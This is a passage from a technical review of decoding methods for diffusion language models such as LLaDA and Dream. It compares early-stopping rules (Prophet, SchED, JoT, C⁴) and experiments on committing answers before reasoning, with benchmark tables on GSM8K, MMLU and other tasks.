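Li and colleagues illustrate early convergence with a simple GSM8K problem. A robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total.

About 10% of the way through, the canvas contains only scattered words about adding blue and white fiber. At about 50%, the first few sentences are nearly complete and the answer is 3, but the explanation of how much white fiber the robe needs is still masked. In the full run, the decoder then fills in 2 / 2 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, and the answer stays the same.

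In this case, the second half of the run added an explanation but did not change the answer. The calculation is easy enough that the model may have done it in a single pass. It may also have guessed, since 3 is a likely answer to a problem about two of something and half as many again. Neither approach would necessarily work on a problem that needs five or six dependent calculations.

### Accuracy and speed

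The table shows Li and colleagues' results for accuracy (in percent) with standard decoding and with Prophet, and the factor by which Prophet reduced the number of steps. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, WinoGrande tests the ability to resolve ambiguous references, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B accuracy | Dream-7B accuracy | LLaDA-8B step reduction | Dream-7B step reduction |
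|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.1 → 54.0 | 67.6 → 66.1 | 2.34× | 2.47× |
| HellaSwag | 68.7 → 70.9 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 2.14× | 2.55× |
| TruthfulQA | 34.4 → 46.1 | 55.6 → 53.2 | 2.31× | 1.83× |
| WinoGrande | 73.8 → 70.5 | 62.5 → 62.0 | 1.71× | 1.45× |
| GSM8K | 77.1 → 77.9 | 75.3 → 74.9 | 1.63× | 1.76× |
| GPQA | 25.2 → 25.7 | 27.0 → 26.6 | 1.82× | 1.66× |
| Countdown | 15.3 → 15.3 | 14.6 → 14.6 | 2.67× | 2.37× |
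| Sudoku | 35.0 → 38.0 | 89.0 → 89.0 | 2.46× | 3.40× |

Most changes are small. The 0.8-point gain on GSM8K amounts to about ten questions, and Li and colleagues also report 76.8% for Prophet, slightly below standard decoding. The GPQA results are weak evidence about whether stopping early is safe, because both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The two largest changes are both for LLaDA, whose accuracy fell by 3.3 points on WinoGrande and rose by 11.7 points on TruthfulQA. Prophet may have kept some correct TruthfulQA answers that later steps would have replaced, but Dream lost 2.4 points on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues mention that scores can fall when a response isn't in the expected format, so part of LLaDA's gain could come from better formatting.

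Prophet saved the most steps on tasks with little or no reasoning to write. For Sudoku, the canvas had only 24 positions, and Dream needed about seven steps instead of 24. On HumanEval, where the answer region is the whole function, Prophet reduced steps by a factor of only 1.2.

One simple alternative to Prophet is to give the standard decoder fewer steps from the start. Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with LLaDA and a canvas of 256 positions:

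| Decoder | Steps | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 22.5 |
| Standard | 64 | 58.8 |
| Standard | 128 | 76.2 |
| Prophet | 160 on average | 77.9 |
| Standard | 256 | 77.1 |

Halving the number of steps lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.9 points, so much of Prophet's saving there doesn't require a stopping rule. On HellaSwag, LLaDA scored 70.5% with half the steps, which accounts for most of Prophet's gain. That run used a fixed number of steps regardless of what the model predicted, whereas Li and colleagues attribute the gain to stopping before later steps can spoil a correct prediction. Prophet's advantage is that it can use more steps on harder questions.

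Prophet also improved accuracy more when standard decoding worked badly. On a GSM8K canvas of 128 positions, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.7% with blocks of 32, and from 33.1% to 52.2% with a single block of 128. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise from large parallel updates. But a longer block mainly gives the decoder more freedom over the order in which it fills positions, and doesn't by itself make it commit more tokens at once. Makarov and colleagues found that LLaDA fills an open canvas with end tokens too early, so Prophet may help by sometimes stopping before this ruins the response.

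At blocks of 32, where standard decoding works well, Prophet's 1.4-point gain is small compared with the 12.0-point gap Wang and colleagues measured between ever-pass and final pass rates on the same canvas length. Prophet therefore mainly saves computation, and it recovers few lost answers.

### Wrong answers that keep changing

A stopping rule could do damage by locking in a wrong answer that the model would have corrected later. Li and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. In most GSM8K samples that ended with a wrong answer, they found that the answer last changed in the final 20% of the run. They conclude that the model is usually uncertain when it is wrong, so the logit gap stays small and Prophet lets decoding continue.

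This evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that the paper measures right and wrong answers differently, reporting when the right ones first appear and when the wrong ones last change. Right answers may also change late, particularly with the cue, because the answer is near the end of the canvas and the decoder doesn't reach the last 32-token block until 87.5% of the way through.

*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* makes a fairer comparison. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) uses Li and colleagues' "Answer:" layout and counts how often the top prediction changes at masked answer positions, for both correct and wrong samples:

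| Model | MMLU, correct | MMLU, wrong | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 32.3 | 51.5 |
| Dream-7B | 2.3 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 58.1 |

Wrong answers changed more, and the model was less confident in them throughout decoding. But the counts for correct GSM8K answers are also high, so many of the tokens in those answers were unsettled for part of the run. Each count adds up the changes at all answer positions, so a count of 32 doesn't mean that the whole answer changed 32 times.

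Other results show that some wrong answers settle early. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that correct answers generally reached high confidence sooner, but on the easiest problems wrong answers did so quickly too. In Kim and Choi's tests with LaViDa, correct and wrong answers settled at almost the same point. On one set of image questions, 98.5% of the canvas set aside for reasoning was still unwritten when correct answers settled, compared with 97.1% for wrong answers. Those questions were multiple-choice, and LaViDa worked on the whole canvas at once, so the results may differ on GSM8K when the model works in blocks.

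*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identified 78 questions on which a model's answers were wrong but highly consistent, both within a run and across 20 runs. These made up 13.4% of all incorrect cases. Confidence can be even less informative when the question contains errors. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) gave a diffusion model corrupted prompts and found that it was highly confident in all 232 of its errors. Its average confidence was 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on correct ones. A left-to-right model in the same test had confidence of at least 0.9 on only 34% of its errors.

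The second, more basic weakness is that stopping early can keep a wrong answer that further denoising would have corrected. Stopping does not reduce accuracy if the answer would have been wrong at the end anyway. But Li and colleagues' own figures show that late corrections are common. Even with the cue, about a quarter of the GSM8K samples that ended correctly had not yet shown the correct answer by the halfway point.

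Prophet is safe only if the logit gap stays small in those runs until the correct answer appears. We can't tell this from the last-change analysis, which covers only runs that end wrong. The GSM8K accuracy results are better evidence, because Prophet stopped well before the end on average and accuracy stayed about the same. Stopping early therefore can't have prevented many more correct answers than it preserved on GSM8K.

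### Tasks without a known answer region

Prophet needs an answer region that the user can identify in advance, so Li and colleagues don't present it as a general method for faster text generation. They expect it to have difficulty with open-ended text, where the answer isn't separate from the rest of the response and may not settle until late. They also fixed the length of the region for each task, which works for short numbers but could fail for longer mathematical answers. They suggest locating the answer automatically in such cases, and training a separate model to decide when to stop on tasks where confidence doesn't reliably indicate correctness.

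For problems with long solutions, the Prophet paper proposes combining the method with distillation, which trains a model to generate text in fewer steps. In a preliminary GSM8K test, the combination reduced the number of steps by a factor of 3.21, compared with 1.63 for Prophet alone.

Lee and colleagues' test shows how much the answer format matters. They used Prophet's published thresholds, but their prompts gave no format instructions beyond asking the model to think step by step on the reasoning problems. They tested Prophet on 100 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP, 200 from MMLU, and all 164 HumanEval problems.

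| Benchmark | Full steps | LLaDA accuracy, % | Steps with Prophet | Dream accuracy, % | Steps with Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64 | 64.0 → 62.5 | 8 | 71.5 → 71.5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 66.0 → 38.0 | 185 | 85.0 → 16.0 | 76 |
| MATH | 256 | 32.0 → 19.0 | 193 | 42.0 → 15.0 | 165 |
| SVAMP | 256 | 81.0 → 40.0 | 160 | 76.0 → 29.0 | 49 |
| HumanEval | 384 | 40.2 → 3.0 | 124 | 45.1 → 0.6 | 29 |

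On MMLU, Prophet saved most of the steps with little loss of accuracy. On the reasoning and programming problems, the losses are far too large to be chance, even with 100 questions. Stopping too early can't fully explain them, since LLaDA ran for 185 steps on GSM8K here and only about 160 in Li and colleagues' test, where accuracy didn't fall. Without a reserved place for the answer, high confidence in the monitored positions may have been only weakly related to whether the solution was finished.

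Running time also fell by less than the number of steps. On GSM8K, LLaDA used 28% fewer steps, which would make it 1.38 times as fast if every step took the same time, but Lee and colleagues measured it as only 1.19 times as fast.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from garbled text rather than wrong calculations. In one GSM8K example, Prophet stopped at step 139, after the correct calculation, 84 − 63 = 21, had been written. The one-pass fill then produced a final sentence that broke off after "more than than". In an SVAMP example, the calculation was also correct, but the last sentence read "SoSo, the would still still 15 cakes cakes." Filling neighboring positions separately naturally produces repetitions like these, because the same word can be the most likely choice for both.

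Lee and colleagues note that their grading program could return an empty answer when a response ended in repeated periods, so it may have marked some responses that contained the right number as wrong. They don't say how many. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant loss of fluency or grammar in their outputs.

Damage that would still leave a usable answer in prose usually stops a program from running. In Lee and colleagues' HumanEval example, Prophet stopped after 127 of 384 steps and produced invalid code, filling in a condition with stray plus signs and an unfinished comparison. Li and colleagues had expected the strict syntax of code to make early stopping safe.

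## Later stopping rules and the cost of committing too soon

Prophet ends the whole run when the model is confident enough, at a single step, about a user-defined answer region. Later rules changed what the decoder measures or how much of the response it fixes at once. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, still ended the whole run at once but measured confidence over the whole response. Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*, made the stopping decision separately for each token. Lee and colleagues tracked the answer and waited until it stopped changing.

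These rules can save most of the steps on short-answer questions. But on grade-school math, the exit rule that preserved accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests rarely stopped early, and nearly all the savings came from committing tokens faster. Committing faster has drawbacks too when the decoder fills positions before generating the text to their left.

| Method | What it watches | When it acts | What it fixes |
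|---|---|---|---|
| SchED (Mohamed and colleagues) | Average logit gap over the whole response | The average reaches a threshold that falls smoothly during the run | All remaining positions |
| JoT (Kohut and colleagues) | Ratio of the two highest probabilities at each masked position | The ratio reaches a threshold that depends on nearby tokens | That position only |
| C⁴ exit rule (Lee and colleagues) | The extracted answer and the model's confidence in it | Confidence is high and the answer has held long enough | All remaining positions |

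### A threshold that falls smoothly

SchED averages the same logit gap as Prophet, but over every position in the response, and stops at the first step where the average reaches τ(p), with p the fraction of steps used so far. Mohamed and colleagues tested three shapes for the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{linear}}(p) = \tau_{\text{high}} - (\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}})\,p$$

$$\tau_{\text{cosine}}(p) = \tau_{\text{low}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}})(1 + \cos \pi p)$$

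$$\tau_{\text{exponential}}(p) = \tau_{\text{low}} + (\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}})\,e^{-kp}$$

The threshold starts at 7.5 and ends at either 2.5 or 0. When it ends at 2.5, the linear and cosine versions both pass through 5.0 at the midpoint, which is the value Prophet uses for the middle third of a run.

Averaging over the whole response removes the need to specify where the answer will be. But the average includes positions the decoder has already filled, and models tend to repeat tokens they can see. The average can therefore probably rise just because more positions have been filled, even if the answer is still changing.

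Mohamed and colleagues tested Dream and LLaDA on ten benchmarks: five multiple-choice sets, GSM8K, question answering, news summarization and two translation sets. The instruction-tuned models ran 3.8 to 4.0 times as fast and kept 99.8% to 100% of their average score. The base models ran only 4% to 14% faster under conservative settings, and at most 2.34 times as fast under looser ones. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which makes the model's uncertainty fall faster during decoding.

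An average over ten benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them, and only GSM8K required a worked mathematical solution. To discourage trading accuracy for speed, the paper also multiplies the speed-up by the fourth power of the fraction of the original score that a method keeps. A method that is four times as fast but keeps only 90% of the score gets 2.6. SchED got between 3.24 and 4.30 on the instruction-tuned Dream model.

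### Stopping one token at a time

JoT never ends the run as a whole. At every step it computes, for each masked position, the ratio $r_i = p_1/p_2$ of the two highest probabilities, and commits the top token if the ratio reaches

$$\tau_i = \tau_{\max} - (\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})\,\phi_i$$

The factor φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many nearby positions are already filled, with the closest ones counting most. If the threshold falls from 90 to 10 as φ rises, a token with no filled neighbors needs a ratio of 90, one with all its neighbors filled on one side needs 50, and one surrounded by filled positions needs 10. Positions that miss their threshold stay in the normal schedule, so if none ever meets it, the run proceeds as usual. On LLaDA, the rule applies only within the current block.

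Kohut and colleagues also estimate how often such a commit is premature. Assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that the correct token is one of its top two. At a ratio of τ, the runner-up holds at most 1/(1 + τ) of the probability the two share, and it needs half to take the lead. Correct probabilities have no predictable drift as more text appears, so the situation resembles a fair game, and the chance that the runner-up ever catches up is at most

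$$\frac{2}{1+\tau}$$

For τ = 90, the maximum value used with Dream, this is 2.2% per token, or at most 5.6 reversals in a 256-token response.

The bound holds only if the model is calibrated. Otherwise, there is a second error term for tokens the model is wrongly confident about, and this term is not guaranteed to shrink at the same rate as the first when the threshold rises. Kohut and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy did not fully recover even at thresholds of 120 to 150.

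The table shows their results for Dream-7B, with accuracy in percent and Prophet's results from the same test.

| Benchmark | Full decoding | JoT | JoT speed-up | Prophet | Prophet speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 78.8 | 5.54× | 68.6 | 2.79× |
| MMLU | 68.2 | 66.7 | 1.57× | 60.2 | 1.40× |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 72.7 | 2.26× | 72.4 | 1.94× |
| HumanEval | 59.1 | 58.5 | 19.60× | 56.7 | 9.17× |

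The MMLU responses were only three tokens long, so there was little to save. LLaDA's largest loss was 3.1 points, on HumanEval. On 500 GSM8K questions, 87.4% of Dream's final answers matched those from full decoding. The other 63 differed, for a net loss of about 11 correct answers. This loss was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.21), which implies that a fair number of answers also changed from wrong to right.

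### When the answer stops changing

To find out how much a stopping rule could save, Lee and colleagues decoded MMLU, GSM8K and MATH questions to the end with LLaDA and recorded when each answer settled. If $a_r$ is the answer extracted at fraction r of the run, the settling point is

$$s = \min\{\,s' : a_r = a_{\text{final}} \text{ for all } r \ge s'\,\}$$

This is the earliest point after which the answer keeps its final value, whether or not that value is correct. Li and colleagues' early-convergence figures for Prophet instead recorded the first appearance of the correct answer, and only in runs that ended correctly. Four invented runs of 100 steps show the difference:

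| Run | First correct answer | Settling point |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from step 10 to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Correct at steps 10–20, wrong until 79, then correct | 10 | 80 |
| Correct at steps 10–70, then the same wrong answer to the end | Run excluded | 71 |
| The same wrong answer from step 5 to the end | Run excluded | 5 |

Measuring by first appearance can make the second run look finished 70 steps too early. The settling point avoids this, but it is defined by the final answer. Stopping the third run at step 50 would have saved a correct answer, yet it counts as too soon by this measure. A rule designed to wait for the settling point will therefore tend to give the same answers as full decoding and lose the same correct ones.

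By this measure, 90% of runs had settled by 4% of the way through on short-answer tasks (about step 3 of 64) and by 96% of the way through on long reasoning tasks (about step 246 of 256).

No fixed stopping point suits both short questions and reasoning problems. Stopping at 0.96 of the run would waste nearly the whole run on most short questions. On reasoning problems, it would save only about ten of 256 steps, and up to a tenth of the answers could still differ from those of full decoding. But the 90% level reflects the slowest runs, and a typical reasoning answer may settle much earlier.

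### Waiting longer after more changes

The settling point is only known after the run has finished, so Lee and colleagues' exit rule has to estimate it. The rule stops at the first step where

$$c_t \ge 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{run}_t \ge \max(3,\ 2 \times \text{changes}_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the model's average top probability over the answer's tokens, run is the number of readings in a row that gave the same answer, and changes is the number of times the answer has changed so far. The rule requires three matching readings in a row if the answer has never changed, and twenty if it has changed ten times. In one MMLU example, the answer switched from D to A and the rule stopped at step 5 of 64. In a GSM8K example where the answer changed many times, it stopped at step 178 of 256, whereas Prophet stopped at step 139.

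The answer must also lie in the current block or an earlier one. This rules out most early exits on long solutions, because the answer usually comes at the end.

The full method, C⁴, adds a second rule that commits tokens faster inside each block. The decoder commits a masked position if its confidence is at least 0.8 and there is at most one uncertain gap to its left in the block. For confident positions further ahead, the decoder waits one step and commits the token if the model still predicts it with enough confidence.

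Lee and colleagues chose the exit settings on 120 examples with LLaDA and kept all settings the same for 12 tasks and for Dream. C⁴ ran 2.6 to 18.6 times as fast as full decoding. The table gives percent accuracy, with average steps in parentheses, for C⁴ and their test of SchED.

| Benchmark (full steps) | LLaDA, full | LLaDA, SchED | LLaDA, C⁴ | Dream, full | Dream, SchED | Dream, C⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
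| MMLU (64) | 64.0 | 61.5 (31.0) | 64.0 (4.8) | 71.5 | 69.0 (13.0) | 70.0 (4.5) |
| GSM8K (256) | 66.0 | 59.0 (224.3) | 64.0 (62.5) | 85.0 | 18.0 (76.9) | 85.0 (54.5) |
| MATH (256) | 32.0 | 26.0 (233.5) | 33.0 (92.5) | 42.0 | 33.0 (199.0) | 42.0 (84.6) |
| SVAMP (256) | 81.0 | 70.0 (196.0) | 81.0 (58.8) | 76.0 | 20.0 (42.9) | 75.0 (42.8) |
| HumanEval (384) | 40.2 | 12.8 (175.7) | 42.1 (39.4) | 45.1 | 1.8 (39.3) | 43.3 (29.2) |

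Each math set had only 100 questions, so C⁴'s loss on GSM8K amounts to two questions. SchED's losses with Dream are much too large to be due to chance. But Lee and colleagues tested SchED under different conditions from Mohamed and colleagues, so these losses don't refute Mohamed and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues used Prophet's high and low thresholds, decoded Dream in blocks of 32 instead of over the whole canvas, and had no SchED settings made for code.

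On SVAMP with Dream, SchED and C⁴ both used about 43 steps, but SchED scored 20% and C⁴ scored 75%. The full schedule commits one token per step, so SchED had to fill roughly 213 positions in a single pass when it stopped. C⁴ had committed more of its text in small groups, with a new prediction after each group. Since the two methods used about the same number of steps, the gap in accuracy must come from how they used those steps and how much they left for the end.

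### Where the savings come from

Lee and colleagues also ran the exit rule without the faster commits. On MMLU, it stopped LLaDA after 7 of 64 steps with no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy stayed at 66%, but its average run took 250 of 256 steps, and Dream always used all 256. C⁴'s savings on GSM8K therefore come almost entirely from committing tokens faster.

Both conditions in the exit rule are necessary. With LLaDA, requiring only a stable answer cut GSM8K accuracy to 33%, and requiring only confidence cut the HumanEval score from 40.2% to 4.9%.

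How well the rule works also depends on the decoder. Lee and colleagues added it to WINO, which commits many tokens at once and later remasks the doubtful ones. Accuracy hardly changed on MMLU but fell by 23 to 36 points on GSM8K, SVAMP and HumanEval. They then tried 45 combinations of settings for each task, but recovering most of the lost accuracy took nearly as many steps as WINO needs without early exit. A stable answer is evidence that the run is finished only under decoders that rarely change an answer after it has held for that long.

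### Postponing uncertain tokens

*Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines a different way of committing too early. Block-by-block decoding fixes the last tokens of a block while everything to their right is still masked, even if a word or two of later text would have made clear what they should be.

The decoder replaces the fixed blocks with a sliding window. The window starts at the leftmost masked position and extends to the right until it holds 16 masked positions or is 128 positions long. Inside the window, the decoder commits tokens with the usual confidence threshold of 0.9. The window grows as the decoder fills the easy positions, so an uncertain token can stay masked while text appears on both sides of it.

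Shu and colleagues tested five models, including LLaDA and Dream, on math, programming and instruction following, with a canvas of 512 positions. Compared with fixed blocks, postponing uncertain tokens improved scores by 1.73% on average and by up to 16.5% in one configuration. It also took 4.4% less time on average. The typical gain is small, but waiting doesn't have to slow decoding, because the method delays only the uncertain tokens and commits the others at the usual rate.

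### Committing ahead of the text to the left

Makarov and colleagues recorded every commit made by four models and then tested which ones caused errors. They call the leftmost masked position the frontier, and a commit to the right of it "ahead". A "fallback" commit is one where no token reached the 0.9 threshold and the decoder took the most confident one anyway.

They first separated two possible causes of error: committing several tokens at once and committing them out of order. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent with windows of 128 or 256 positions, which are wider than the blocks these models normally decode in. NLD stands for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, and A and B are two prompts.

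| Model (window) | Anywhere, several per step | Anywhere, one per step | Frontier only, one per step | Frontier only, several per step | Anywhere, several, end token only at frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLD-3B (128) | 79.1 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| NLD-8B (128) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, A (256) | 50.6 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| LLaDA, B (256) | 35.5 | 36.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
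| Fast-dLLM v2 (128) | 79.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 79.5 |

Slowing down to one token per step hardly helps if the decoder can still pick tokens anywhere in the window. Keeping to the frontier recovers most of the loss, even with several tokens per step. The decoder then commits an unbroken run of high-confidence tokens starting at the frontier, or only the frontier token if its confidence is low.

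The last column shows that the cause differs by model. For NLD, almost the whole loss on GSM8K comes from end-of-sequence tokens that the decoder commits too early, because the rest of the solution then has to fit in front of them. With NLD-3B and a window of 256, 139 GSM8K answers had an end token committed one to four positions past the frontier, usually by the fallback, and only 1% of those answers were correct. The same model solved 84% of these problems when it could commit an end token only at the frontier. For Fast-dLLM v2, early end tokens cause almost none of the loss, which comes from ordinary words and numbers. LLaDA has both problems.

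Committing ahead also saves very little time. About 60% to 64% of positions first reached the threshold within seven positions of the frontier, and fewer than 1.5% first reached it at a distance of 16. Across 34 combinations of model, task and window, the frontier-only decoder committed at least 92% as many tokens per pass as the unrestricted one.

### Which commits start the failures

Makarov and colleagues traced individual failures by comparing each run with a strictly left-to-right run on the same problem and finding the first commit that differed. Fallback commits made up only 11% to 35% of all commits, but they were the first difference in 61% to 72% of the failures that left-to-right decoding avoided. They were also the first difference in most of the cases where the unrestricted decoder was right and the left-to-right one was wrong, though these cases were less common than the failures.

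Low confidence explains only part of the risk. In the three models trained to decode in blocks, an ahead commit was about 8 to 15 times as likely to start a departure from the left-to-right run as a frontier commit with the same confidence. For LLaDA, the factor was below 2 for all departures and below 1 for harmful ones. A confidence threshold alone therefore can't identify the dangerous commits, at least in the block-trained models. This is a problem for JoT, which lowers its threshold next to any filled position, including one on the right. But Makarov and colleagues didn't test JoT or Dream.

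They then reran failed answers, but let the decoder commit only at the frontier during the step where the failure began. After that step, decoding continued as before. For Fast-dLLM v2 on GSM8K, this repaired 47.4% of the failures, compared with 8.2% when they changed a similar earlier step. For NLD-3B with a window of 128, the figures were 44.2% and 29.2%. The smaller difference suggests that NLD-3B's failures often don't depend on one particular commit.

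The result seems to conflict with Shu and colleagues' method, which gains accuracy by letting the decoder move past an uncertain token. How far the decoder moves ahead may partly explain the difference. When Makarov and colleagues let LLaDA commit up to 16 positions past the frontier, it scored 80.6% on GSM8K, close to the 82.3% of the frontier-only decoder and far above the 35.5% of the unrestricted one. Fast-dLLM v2, however, lost 4 points at a distance of only eight positions. Moving a short distance past an uncertain token may therefore be safe for some models, but an early exit fills every remaining position at once, so it commits tokens far ahead of the frontier in any model.

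The losses are largest when the window is wider than the blocks a model trained on. When NLD's window matched its training block size of 32, restricting it to the frontier changed math accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The same restriction still raised Fast-dLLM v2's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.3 points, to 86.1%, with a window of 32. The tests covered math, code, translation and summarization, where writing from left to right is natural. They did not include Sudoku or planning, where other orders can help.

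## Fixing the answer before the reasoning: experiments on order

Makarov and colleagues found that LLaDA makes more mistakes when it can commit tokens far ahead of the leftmost unfilled position. The answer is probably the riskiest token to commit early, because later reasoning can no longer change it. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B, with a canvas of 512 positions and no blocks, committed the answer before most of the reasoning in 74% of its MATH-500 responses. In a separate controlled test on three models, delaying the answer raised accuracy by more than delaying a reasoning token for the same time.

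In a fact-checking experiment, though, LLaDA became less accurate when it had to write most of its justification before giving a verdict.

### Measuring the order

Yeom and colleagues log the step at which the decoder commits each token and express it as a fraction of the run. They then compare two medians:

$$g = t_{\text{answer}} - t_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Here t_answer is the median commit time of the answer's tokens, and t_reasoning is the median for the reasoning printed before it. A response is answer-first if g is negative, meaning t_answer is less than t_reasoning. Backfill is the reasoning tokens that the decoder commits after the answer. For LLaDA-8B on MATH-500, t_answer was typically 0.23 and t_reasoning 0.50, so the answer became permanent around step 117 of 512.

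The comparison decoder uses frontier gating, which allows commits only at the leftmost masked position and the 15 positions after it. The model still predicts the whole canvas, and the decoder commits the same number of tokens per step. Both decoders suppress end tokens, so the early endings that ruin many whole-canvas runs have little effect on the comparison.

Ordinary block-by-block decoding has a similar effect. With blocks of 32 tokens, LLaDA-8B never fixed the answer before the reasoning on MATH-500. Fixing the answer early is therefore mainly a problem in whole-canvas decoding, and it probably explains few of the lost answers that Wang and colleagues found with block decoding.

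Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) had already noticed in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* that whole-canvas decoding often produces a wrong answer first and a rationale afterward. In one example, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The correct total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64. LLaDA's response correctly has eight glasses at each price, but then multiplies $5 by six and the reduced price, miscalculated as $3.60, by five. The results, $30 and $18, don't follow from the sentences around them, as one might expect if the model had fitted the calculation to a total it had already generated.

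### A step-by-step prompt with a side effect

Yeom and colleagues compared two prompts on GSM8K. One specified only how to phrase the final answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step." The table shows LLaDA-8B's accuracy in percent on 1,069 questions.

| Prompt | Unrestricted | Frontier gating | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 76.9 | 82.5 | 5.6 |
| Step by step | 74.3 | 83.2 | 8.9 |

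The step-by-step prompt was meant to make the model reason before answering, but under unrestricted decoding it raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Accuracy with gating hardly changed.

The gain from gating was 3.3 points larger with the step-by-step prompt (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). On an earlier set of 247 questions, the difference was 7.7 points, but the researchers had used that set to develop their analysis, so the smaller estimate is more reliable. On MATH-500, they found no clear effect of the extra sentence for any of the three models.

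Gating helped most when the answer had been fixed before the reasoning. With the format-only prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors and 16.4% of the other errors. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this gap, because answer-first responses were more common on problems that needed more steps, which are presumably harder to correct. But gating also changes an answer-first run much more than a run that was already mostly in order. A larger change is more likely to correct a wrong answer, whatever caused the mistake, so these figures alone aren't enough to conclude that the early answer caused the error.

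A third prompt asked for only the answer. All the decoders then produced identical output because a seven-token response fits inside the gated window. LLaDA-8B still solved 45.7% of the earlier 247 questions this way, compared with 77.7% when it could write out its reasoning under unrestricted decoding.

### Short canvases and early answers

On MATH-500, the accuracy lost to unrestricted decoding depended on canvas length. The table gives the median share of reasoning that was backfill under unrestricted decoding and, in parentheses, the accuracy gain from gating in percentage points.

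| Canvas | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% (+9.3) | 84% (+13.0) | 2% (+3.2) |
| 512 | 77% (+8.1) | 80% (+6.9) | 2% (+2.4) |
| 768 | 46% (+1.2) | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 | 2% (+0.4) | 6% (+4.9) | 1% (+5.3) |

For LLaDA-8B, the accuracy gain from gating almost disappears at 1,024 positions, probably because the model already does most of its reasoning before the answer at that length. Multiplying the reported shares by the canvas lengths gives about 49 positions of reasoning before the answer on the shortest canvas without gating, 113 at 512 and 317 at 1,024. With gating, the figure is about 490 at both 512 and 1,024, so gating adds about 160 positions of earlier reasoning on the longest canvas.

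The medians combine two kinds of run, those with little backfill and those with more. About a fifth of LLaDA-8B's responses had less than 10% backfill at 512 positions, and more than half did at 1,024. The longer canvas seems to move many responses into the low-backfill group.

In *HiLo-RD*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a reason why a short canvas might make the answer appear earlier. They took 20 problems that LLaDA-8B got wrong with 512 positions but right with 1,024, and stopped each short run just before the model committed its first word or number near the end of the response. The model gave that token an average probability of 46.3%. When they added 512 masked positions to the right and changed nothing else, the probability fell to 0.25%. With padding hidden from the model instead, it was 46.2%. The model apparently treats the end of the visible canvas as the place for a conclusion,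 and can fill in the conclusion long before the text leading up to it.

Dream had very little backfill at any length, yet gating still improved its accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points. Part of the gain at 1,024 positions comes from 54 unrestricted responses that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. Without them, the gain is 1.0 point and its interval includes zero. Dream usually produces the answer late, possibly because it was adapted from a left-to-right model.

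Yeom and colleagues tried gate widths from 1 to 128 positions on LLaDA-8B. All of them beat unrestricted decoding, but accuracy didn't steadily improve as the gate narrowed and the answer came later. The gate seems to help by keeping the decoder from jumping to the far end of the canvas.

### Withholding the answer

To test whether the timing of the answer itself affects accuracy, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems. Each had the correct number and three wrong ones of similar size, labeled A to D. The canvas contained 280 masked positions for reasoning, followed by "Final answer:" and one masked position for the letter.

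Each model answered every question under three conditions:

- In the free run, the decoder could fill the answer slot at any time.
- In the answer delay, it couldn't fill the slot before step 140, about halfway through.
- In the matched delay, it could fill the slot freely but had to leave one reasoning position masked until step 140. This was the position whose commit time in the free run was closest to the answer's, usually within one step.

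| Model | Free run, % | Matched delay, % | Answer delay, % | Answer minus matched, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 13.9 |

Unlike the GSM8K correction rates, this is causal evidence. The researchers chose which position to withhold and compared the same model on the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. The matched delay also shows that postponing just any early token would not help as much. If anything, it disturbed the order of later commits more than the answer delay did, but it changed fewer answers.

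The delay mostly corrected mistakes. For LLaDA-8B, it turned 4.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. For Dream, the figures were 18.0% and 3.6%. The answers that became wrong are a small example of the opposite problem, in which more denoising loses a correct answer.

Dream got far more of these questions wrong in the free run and so had more room to improve, so its much larger gain doesn't mean that it is more prone to answering too soon. LLaDA-1.5 and Dream both filled the slot after about two steps, but their gains differed by more than 11 points.

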